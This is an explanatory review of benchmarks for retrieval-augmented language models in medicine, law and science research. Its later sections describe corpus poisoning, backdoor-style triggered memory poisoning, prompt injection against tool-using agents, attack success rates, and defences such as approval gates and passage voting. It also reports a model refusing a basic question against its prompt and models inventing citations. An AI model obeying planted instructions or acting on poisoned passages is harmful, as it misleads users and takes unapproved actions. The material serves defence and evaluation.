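*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions written from the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the mouth. Each model served as its own control, answering with and without a fixed pipeline that searched the guideline, so differences between models can't be mistaken for an effect of retrieval. The pipeline merged BM25 and embedding results, reranked the best 20 passages and gave the model the top five. Recall@5 was 92%.

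Three specialists in oral surgery graded the answers. The researchers deleted the citations to hide which answers used retrieval, but the specialists still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their expectations could have influenced their grades. Vollmer and colleagues put more weight on an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which compared each answer with a reference answer from the guideline. The table shows the judge's results.

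| Model | Hallucinated answers, no retrieval (%) | Hallucinated answers, with retrieval (%) | Gain in accuracy (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 4 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26 | 2 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58 | 6 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36 | 4 | 0.94 |

The accuracy gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek are small enough to be due to chance, perhaps partly because both models already scored near the top of the scale. The judge may share the specialists' bias, since the researchers validated it against them. But the judge wasn't simply rewarding longer answers, because retrieval cut the average answer from 484 words to 264.

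The questions suited retrieval because 17 of the 50 asked how strongly the guideline recommends something or how good the evidence is, and a model could hardly answer those correctly without the guideline.

*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit with human graders. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded answers to 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowed arteries in the neck. A fixed retrieval pipeline raised GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 70.6%.

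The four models that used retrieval gave 50 wrong answers in total, and Vach and colleagues traced 40 of these to the search. Some passages covered the right artery but the wrong treatment (surgery instead of a stent, or the reverse), and some tables had become unreadable when the program extracted the text. The models misread or misused adequate passages in only eight cases. In a separate test on 384 generated questions, BM25 found the source passage 82.0% of the time and the pipeline's embedding model 74.7%, but the difference could be due to chance.

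### Questions that the guidelines do not cover

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieval slightly lowered both tested models' scores for understanding the question, reasoning and recalling knowledge. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and the medical model MedGemma 27B, answered 63 open questions about HIV care, ranging from basic facts to complicated patient histories. A fixed pipeline searched American, European and World Health Organization guidelines.

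One question was which cells HIV mainly infects. This is basic biology, but a model declined to answer because the retrieved excerpts didn't mention it, even though the prompt told the models to fall back on their medical judgment in such cases.

Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues then removed the questions to which a model had responded that the guidelines lacked the necessary information. On the remaining questions, retrieval helped Llama with standard and complex patient cases but still hurt it on simple questions. MedGemma improved only on standard cases and did worse on simple questions and complex cases. When retrieval hurt performance, the models often described the excerpts instead of answering the question.

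So gaps in the guidelines explain part of the original drop. However, the second comparison is biased towards retrieval, because the researchers used the models' responses to decide which questions to remove, and this also removed cases in which a model had wrongly declined to answer. GPT-4o assigned the scores. Four clinicians checked its scoring on nine answers, and it ranked them much as the clinicians did but rated their safety 1.22 points higher on a five-point scale.

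### Where medical pipelines lose information

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage of a fixed pipeline. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half of the questions came from patients, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers listed the facts an adequate answer must include, 1,924 in all. The experts made 80,482 judgments.

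1. **Retrieval.** Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained a necessary fact. For 31% of the questions, none did. All the passages together covered 40.7% of the necessary facts.
2. **Selection.** GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received (48.5%), and most of the passages it did cite were irrelevant.
3. **Answering.** The share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually correct fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. Llama's fell by one point, to 38.5%.

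Some of the irrelevant material ended up in the answers. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama used them. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a study it cited had used that dose, but the study hadn't examined whether the dose was safe.

Retrieval also made the models leave out facts they could supply without it. When the retriever missed a necessary fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without passages. The models seem to have treated the passages as the limit of what to include. A doctor would find this hard to notice, because an answer that lacks a warning can still read well.

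Citations were unreliable too. About a third of Llama's references and a ninth of GPT-4o's didn't match any retrieved passage. The researchers checked a sample of these by hand and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of Llama's and 13.3% of GPT-4o's.

Kim and colleagues tried to repair the pipeline in two ways. The model first reasoned about the case, and the retriever searched with that reasoning. A filter trained on the experts' judgments then discarded passages that looked irrelevant. The table shows how accuracy changed, compared with no retrieval, on 1,278 published cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. (A revision of the paper added newer models, including GPT-5.4.)

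| Model | Ordinary retrieval (points) | Repaired retrieval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval hurt the strongest model the most, and the repaired version didn't help it. Its training had probably covered most of the relevant medicine, so the retrieved passages added little and could still lead it to wrong answers. The tests didn't include material that its training wouldn't have covered, such as a hospital's own protocols or a guideline published last month.

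The repairs had limits even for weaker models. In one case, Llama's reasoning pointed to the wrong infection, so the search returned evidence about that infection and none about the right one. Clinicians found that the system missed a serious or urgent diagnosis in six of 40 real dermatology cases without retrieval, and in the same number with either version of retrieval.

In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care. Only 47 of the studies evaluated the retriever separately, and 140 did all their testing offline, away from clinical work.

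### Hallucination in commercial legal tools

Lawyers need answers with sources they can check, and vendors have sold retrieval as a way to provide them. In 2023 and 2024, some advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools with 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. All three used RAG, though the vendors published little about how the tools worked. The researchers registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't pick ones the tools were known to get wrong.

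They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. To count as grounded, an answer needed more than support from the retrieved documents, because its source also had to be the law that governs the question. An answer that accurately reported an overruled case would therefore fail.

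| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore probably helped the legal research tools, although they may differ from GPT-4 in other ways. Ask Practical Law AI had a hallucination rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, it hallucinated on nearly half, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

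Many of the errors came with citations to real cases, so a lawyer who only checked that the cases existed would have missed them. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. It also wrote that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI was asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and offered a real case by another judge.

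The vendors objected to the Stanford study. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis added that it had promised only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not that its answers would be perfect. This promise is much weaker than it sounds, because a link to a real case is of little use if the case doesn't support the answer.

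Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said in a statement published by infoDOCKET that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for researching cases and statutes. That seems fair, since the tool searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains many of its incomplete answers. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, wrote for Thomson Reuters that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in internal tests, and that the study included kinds of questions customers rarely ask. But Magesh and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on general legal research, including bar-exam questions, so unusual questions can't fully explain the errors.

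### Newer evidence from law

The products in that study are now old. Magesh and colleagues tested them between March and May 2024, and the journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), reports the same range of rates. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a version of CoCounsel that August.

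Errors have continued. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found mistakes in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after that release. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that has counted 2,203 court matters in which AI hallucinations came up, 1,264 of them in 2026. The problem is therefore common, but the count doesn't give any tool's error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, August 2026) describes a test in which attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks, but Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which designed the benchmark.

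Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an independent comparison from July 2025, tested ChatGPT and three smaller legal products: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 questions without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, while practising lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored 69%.

ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products on average, but its sources scored six points lower. The lawyers scored lower partly because they wrote shorter answers that left out elements of the reference answer, but they still did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. Vendors could withdraw before publication, which may have kept weaker products out of the results.

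*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against a much harder standard. Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions about US law, each with a list of criteria for a correct answer (9.4 on average). The agents could search the web and a database of court opinions, read full documents and take up to three hours. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and all its citations checked out.

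| Agent | Fully correct (%) | Partial credit (%) | Fully correct without tools (%) | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9 | 85.4 | 8.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 83.4 | 6.8 | 66.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5 | 85.6 | 7.3 | 52.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5 | 75.3 | 2.9 | 112.3 |

Searching raised scores substantially. Some of the gain may come from the citation check, since a model without tools has to recall web addresses from memory, but Claude Opus 4.8's partial credit also rose, from 63.0% to 85.4%. Agents that searched more did not necessarily do better. Kimi K2.6 made four times as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8 but was fully correct about a third as often.

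Bad citations alone caused few of the failures. In 4.3% of attempts, the answer met every criterion but failed because a cited page was invalid or didn't contain the authority the agent claimed. Agents much more often missed one of the most important criteria, such as the central legal conclusion (29.5% of questions). They also did worse when they had to reconcile several authorities or conflicting ones, getting 20.4% of those questions fully correct, compared with 29.9% of other questions.

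GPT-5.4 graded the answers. In a check on 45 answers, its pass-or-fail grades matched the majority verdict of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, roughly as often as the attorneys agreed with one another. The models all date from February to June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

### Reading the scientific literature

PaperQA2 is an agent that searches scientific papers, follows their citations, and summarises the relevant passages before it answers. Its main test, LitQA2, has 248 questions about findings in the literature. According to *Aviary* (2024), PaperQA2 matched human experts in accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and beat them in precision (the share of attempted questions answered correctly). It gave fewer wrong answers than the experts because it declined to answer more often when it was unsure.

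*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), written by the agent's developers, also reports that the agent's summaries of scientific topics were more factual on average than Wikipedia's. Each query cost between $1 and $3. The developers also used the agent to look for contradictions between papers, which one expert described as the hardest of the many tasks they had tried.

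Few of the questions that researchers bring to the literature have a single right answer. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a retrieval pipeline for broader questions, which require a summary of many papers. Experts compared its answers with 108 written by other experts. They preferred the pipeline's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used a small 8-billion-parameter model. Even with the small model, the pipeline roughly tied with the experts, which is impressive for a model that size. The pipeline's answers did especially well on coverage and organisation, and a reader can prefer a more complete answer without checking every claim in it.

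Researchers and doctors can now buy many tools of this kind. *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models' Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, Undermind, Consensus, SciSpace, Elicit, MediSearch, EvidenceHunt and Scite on 12 clinical questions. ChatGPT wrote the questions and collected the key concepts from all the answers, and information scientists advised at each step. The tools did not differ significantly in how many essential concepts they covered, and none consistently covered them all.

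With only 12 questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the tools. It also measured coverage against the tools' combined answers, so a fact that all eight left out wouldn't have lowered any tool's coverage.

### How the retriever and the scoring change the result

Even with the same documents and questions, the choice of retriever can make a system look much better or worse. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight fixed pipelines on 317 questions about the European Union's data-protection law (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. They split each answer into claims and checked each one against the evidence. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support.

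| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, embeddings | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

GPT-5 did better with BM25 on both laws, while GPT-4 did better with embeddings. A company that chose its retriever by testing GPT-4 and later switched to GPT-5 would have had the worse of the two retrievers for its new model.

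These rates also depend on counting whole answers. With BM25, only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were hallucinated on average, but a typical answer contained 18 claims, so a fifth of the answers had at least one bad claim. Length probably hurt Westlaw's tool in the same way, since its answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI averaged 219. (Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the ordinary rate, but for four of the eight systems it does on the civil code, so it is hard to know what it measures.)

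Results on questions with a false premise can depend heavily on the grading rule. On a separate set of 142 questions by legal experts, Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates when the question contained a mistaken assumption. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, however, were most accurate on this kind of question. One likely reason is that Magesh's team marked a refusal to answer these questions as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources, but marked a refusal on any other question as incomplete.

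Partial credit explains much of the gap between the products that scored 74 to 78% in Vals AI's 2025 test and the agent that scored 42.9% in its 2026 test. The agent scored 85.4% when it received credit for incomplete answers. The tests also used different questions and graders, so comparing the scores doesn't show how much legal AI improved between them.

Expert graders can also change their standards. In the first round of the oral-cancer study, the specialists found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval and in 7.3% of answers from a version of ChatGPT that could search the guideline, which suggested that retrieval was harmful. The automated judge later found hallucinations in 36% of Mistral's answers without retrieval and 4% with it. When the specialists graded again, they found hallucinations in 16.5% of answers overall, close to the judge's 18.2% and more than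 they had found for any system in the first round.

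## What happens when the retrieved material is wrong or planted?

An agent can find the right page of the pump manual, read it correctly and cite it, and still give the technician a wrong figure because the page is wrong. Most bad documents result from honest mistakes. For example, the manufacturer may raise the specified torque for the seal-housing bolts from 45 to 52 newton-metres, while the old edition of the manual stays in the plant's folder beside the new one. But an attacker may also plant documents in the corpus that the retriever will find and that will mislead the model (corpus poisoning), or hide text in a document so that the model mistakes the text for an instruction (prompt injection).

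Honest mistakes and attacks need different remedies. Deleting the old edition solves the bolt problem because nobody is trying to put it back, but an attacker can study whatever filter the plant installs and write something that gets past it.

### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a retrieved document and the model's parametric knowledge, or between two documents. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the first kind. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer, and then changed the answer in the document. They multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with versions that ranged from believable ("Rob Greene" for "Bob Green") to silly ("Blob Lawnface").

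Six models answered the questions with and without the documents. The first three columns of figures cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The last covers cases where the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong.

| Model | Adopted the false value (%) | Kept its right answer (%) | Gave some other answer (%) | Adopted the right value from the document (%) |
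|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 84.1 |

Claude Opus accepted corrections as often as GPT-4o did but adopted about half as many false values, so a model can adopt fewer false values without rejecting more corrections. Both rates matter because a model that ignored every document would never adopt a false value from one, but it would also be useless for retrieval.

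The models were more likely to reject values that were further from the truth. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but stayed at 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. The agent might therefore reject a figure in the pump manual with a misplaced decimal point, but it would probably accept one that is 15% too low.

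Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their own answer, but the effect was modest. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer, its chance of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. This effect would not protect the plant from a false manual entry for fault code E-4107, because the model has no knowledge of that code to set against the manual.

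Wu and colleagues also tried a correction that kept the model's own answer whenever the model had higher relative confidence in it than in the answer it gave with the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also ignored correct documents about four times as often.

These models are old, and the test contains far more errors than an ordinary corpus. The closest equivalent for newer models is the test by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, in which large models replaced a right answer with a false one in 10 to 22% of cases, depending on the prompt. Models have probably improved, but it is unclear by how much, because the two tests used different questions and edits.

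### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper because its results are unreliable, it publishes a notice, but copies of the paper usually stay online. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. For 79% of the papers in a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A retriever searching that collection could return those papers without any warning that they had been retracted.

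Models' parametric knowledge doesn't make up for the missing warnings. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models offline on 161 high-profile retracted articles. Depending on the model, they wrongly labeled the article as not retracted in 82 to 88% of cases. They raised only 55 false alarms for 34,070 sound articles, so they seem to treat a paper as valid unless their training strongly indicates otherwise. In an earlier test, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall's team had ChatGPT evaluate 217 retracted or disputed articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problem.

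Commercial research tools can look up whether a paper has been retracted, but many failed to do so when tested. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five requests correctly for eight of the papers. The three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not do this for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own databases, which may not pick up recent retractions.

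A tool can also avoid retracted papers by inventing references instead. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots 93 questions of the form "Which study concludes that...", each written to match one retracted paper on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in fewer than two-thirds of those. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but invented a reference in 82 of its answers.

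Better data about the documents seems to help a lot. When MIT Technology Review asked research tools about a set of retracted papers in 2025, Consensus cited 18 of them without noting the retractions. Consensus then began using retraction data from publishers, data aggregators and Retraction Watch's database, and it cited five in a repeat of the test. The plant could do the same with its manuals by recording which edition is current and excluding the others from the search.

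### The dispute over the Pravda network

A web document can also be wrong because a government wants people to believe a false claim. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English-language sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. Some researchers therefore suspect that the network is targeting AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

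NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports an audit of ten chatbots on 15 false narratives that the network had spread. The auditors tested each narrative with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of the 450 responses and refuted it in 48%. For example, six of the ten gave reasons why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, although he had not banned it and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

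Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied to the earlier audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times from Britain and Switzerland, and only 5% of the 416 responses supported a false claim. They criticised the audit for using obscure prompts, withholding the full list, and failing to separate claims that a chatbot repeated from claims it flagged as disinformation.

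The two studies are much closer on how often chatbots link to the network. Pravda stories appeared in 12% of the responses in NewsGuard's audit and 8% in the later one. Much of the disagreement about repeated claims may therefore come from the prompts and the scoring. NewsGuard designed a third of its prompts to produce misinformation, and it counted a false claim as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated it with a caution. The studies also tested different sets of chatbots.

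The dispute is also about why the links appear. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 responses that cited Pravda sites, 14 answered highly specific prompts taken from the audit, and 20 answered prompts the researchers wrote to match details found only in Pravda stories. They argue that if the network had influenced the models broadly, its sites should also have appeared in answers about well-known false claims.

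That is good evidence about when Pravda links appear, but the two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will end up as the only source on many minor subjects, whether or not it targets them. The test also provides little evidence about training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often use for training, and further signs that models had trained on it. Neither finding shows how much the network changes a model's answers.

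Later tests fit the data-void explanation fairly well. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about recent false narratives that fact-checkers had already examined. The chatbots refuted about three-quarters of the narratives and failed less often than ordinary search results. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots on subjects selected because they had little or no mainstream coverage, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated about 70% of the contested or false claims.

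However, the models didn't always endorse the claims they repeated. Mistral did so 48% of the time, and Claude 28%. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. That is probably the best an agent can do when only one side has published anything. Over eight attempts at the same question, Mistral's answers ranged from reporting no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

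Blocking known propaganda sites may not remove their claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose searches returned those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample is too small to rule out a real effect. One reason could be that other sites carry the same material. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found ChatGPT citing an obscure Azerbaijani site's repost of an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT. In that study, 18% of chatbot responses about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-linked sources, but only two links led to the Pravda network.

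### How a planted passage misleads a model

One person can exploit a data void in an afternoon. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who wrote a page on his own website ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not.

A planted passage has to pass two tests. The retriever must return it, and the model must then believe it:

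$$P(\text{misled}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the retriever returns the planted passage for 60% of the relevant questions, and the model gives the passage's answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds for 30% of the questions. The hot-dog page was effective at both steps because no other page covered the subject and the models had learned nothing that contradicted it.

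A large corpus offers little protection against planted passages, because the retriever passes on only the few highest-ranked passages, and a planted one competes only with those on the same subject. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five planted texts per target question to collections of millions, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. In *AgentPoison*, published the same year, Chen, Xiang and colleagues poisoned less than 0.1% of agents' memory or knowledge bases and reported success rates above 80%. The attack took effect only when a request contained a particular trigger, and performance on other requests fell by less than 1%, so ordinary testing would probably have missed it.

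Both attacks are from 2024, and in both the researchers could add entries to the corpus directly. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies a more realistic route, through sites that anyone can edit or post to, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Deep-research agents run many web searches and then write a report. For subjects such as investments, medicine and restaurants, the agents kept returning to the same pages on these sites. A short addition to one such page reached the agent in 57 to 76% of its runs on a subject, and the agent cited it in 38 to 51% of its reports. Running several searches therefore doesn't necessarily help an agent avoid a bad page.

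An attacker can also make a claim more believable by making one source look like many. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, describes a study he co-wrote for the think tank Demos on the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation that presents itself as a human-rights group. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of its articles and collected 3,000 responses from five models, according to Euronews (2026). Of these responses, 16.6% served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% discussed the claims without warning that the source was illegitimate. The responses cited the operation's material through 437 different links, which a reader could easily mistake for wide agreement.

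### Why agents that act have more to lose

Prompt injection plants instructions in the retrieved text, so it can work without misleading the model about any fact. A model receives the user's request and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates material to read from instructions to follow. If a contractor's inspection report contains a hidden instruction for the maintenance agent, the agent may follow it.

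When the retrieved material is wrong or planted, a chatbot that only answers questions usually gives a bad answer, which a technician may notice before touching a pump. An agent with tools can reserve the wrong part, send a supplier's prices to an outsider or mark a safety inspection complete when nobody carried it out, all before anyone reads its final message. If the agent also saves notes for later tasks, a false note can mislead it long after someone has deleted the original document.

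Agents also read more passages, so they are more likely to encounter a planted one. Suppose one in every thousand passages that a search returns is planted, and that the planted passages are scattered at random. A pipeline that reads three passages has a 0.3% chance of reading a planted one. An agent that runs twenty searches with five results each reads 100 passages, which raises the chance to 9.5%.

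Developers now report how well their models resist such attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded about 4.7% of the time on a set of strong attacks assembled by the security company Gray Swan. The attacker succeeded at least once in about 34% of cases with ten attempts and about 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would almost always succeed, so the model must have resisted some attacks very consistently. Newer models may well do better, but a company should look at the figure for many attempts, because an attacker who can edit a web page can keep trying.

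The safest response is to limit what the agent can do after it has read something untrusted. The plant might let the agent reserve a strainer on its own but require a supervisor's approval before it closes an inspection or sends a file outside the company. This works even when the text misleads the model, but a supervisor has to be available and has to read each request carefully before approving it.

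### Defences and their costs

A company can start by limiting who can add or change documents. If only two engineers can edit the manuals, an outsider can't plant a passage there. But the company would then lose useful material from everyone else, such as technicians' notes on which repairs worked. The same problem arises on the web. When Zhang and colleagues removed user-generated pages from the agents' results, the attack stopped, but the reports got worse. Simple programs for spotting suspicious text didn't reliably find the planted material or its effects.

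Provenance is a record of where each document came from, who changed it and when. A stored checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can be used to check whether anyone has altered the file since its approval. These records help detect tampering and outdated editions, but they can't show that a document is true. An engineer with permission to edit a manual can enter a false figure, by accident or on purpose, and the record will look normal.

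Checking several sources can catch errors that checking provenance misses. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each question, GPT-4o adopted the false value in 38% of cases instead of 58%. The extra text also made correct documents harder to use, and Claude Opus adopted the right value in 78% of cases instead of 90%. Checking more sources helps little unless they are independent. Twenty sites that copy one press release amount to one source, and in a data void there may be no second source.

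### A vote with ten passages

RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, changes how the model reads its sources. In an ordinary prompt, one planted passage can affect how the model interprets all the others, for example by claiming that they are out of date. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. In its simplest form, it works like this:

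1. The retriever returns ten passages.
2. The model answers the question ten times, seeing a different passage each time, and abstains if the passage doesn't contain an answer.
3. A program counts the answers and returns the most common one. (For longer answers, it can count important words instead.)

Suppose the technician asks how tightly to bolt the seal housing, and two of the ten passages are planted. The correct figure is now 52 newton-metres.

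| Passages | Number | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Current manual, data sheet and other up-to-date documents | 5 | 52 |
| Old edition of the manual | 1 | 45 |
| Pages that don't give a figure | 2 | None |
| Planted passages | 2 | 90 |

The answer is 52, by five votes to two. The attacker could do slightly better by planting the old figure, since 45 would then get three votes, but it would still lose. In general, if the honest passages give *a* votes to the right answer and *b* to the most popular wrong one, *m* planted passages cannot change the result as long as

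$$a - b > m$$

Here *a* − *b* is 4, so three planted passages could not change the answer, but four might. Five planted texts, the number used in *PoisonedRAG*, could change it if the retriever returned all five and the votes from the other passages stayed the same.

Voting protects facts that appear in many documents better than facts that appear in few. Only page 212 explains E-4107, so two planted passages about that code would win by two votes to one. Requiring at least three votes before the agent answers would block the planted answer, but it would also block the correct answer when no one had attacked the system. Voting doesn't help with outdated documents either. Soon after the manufacturer changes the figure, five documents might still give 45 and only the new manual 52, so the old figure would win.

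The ten readings take less compute than ten ordinary prompts, because each contains only one passage, and they can run at the same time. An agent that makes twenty searches would still need 200 readings. A more serious limitation is that the answer may be spread across several passages. The instruction to clean the strainer is on page 212 and the strainer's part number is in Appendix C, so a model given only one of these passages at a time can't determine which part to order.

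## Can retrieval supply dangerous knowledge that training left out?

A search tool can give a model dangerous facts that its developer removed from the training data, just as it gives the maintenance agent the meaning of E-4107. Much of what developers remove is dual-use, meaning it has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm.

Filtering and retrieval conflict most in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that hosts a model can check requests and limit what the model can search, but someone who downloads a model can connect it to any search engine.

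### Removing biology from the training data

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the knowledge in its parameters. A few hundred steps of further training can often undo this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter that works in two stages:

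1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from thousands of papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data. About 92% pass this way.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges sensitive.

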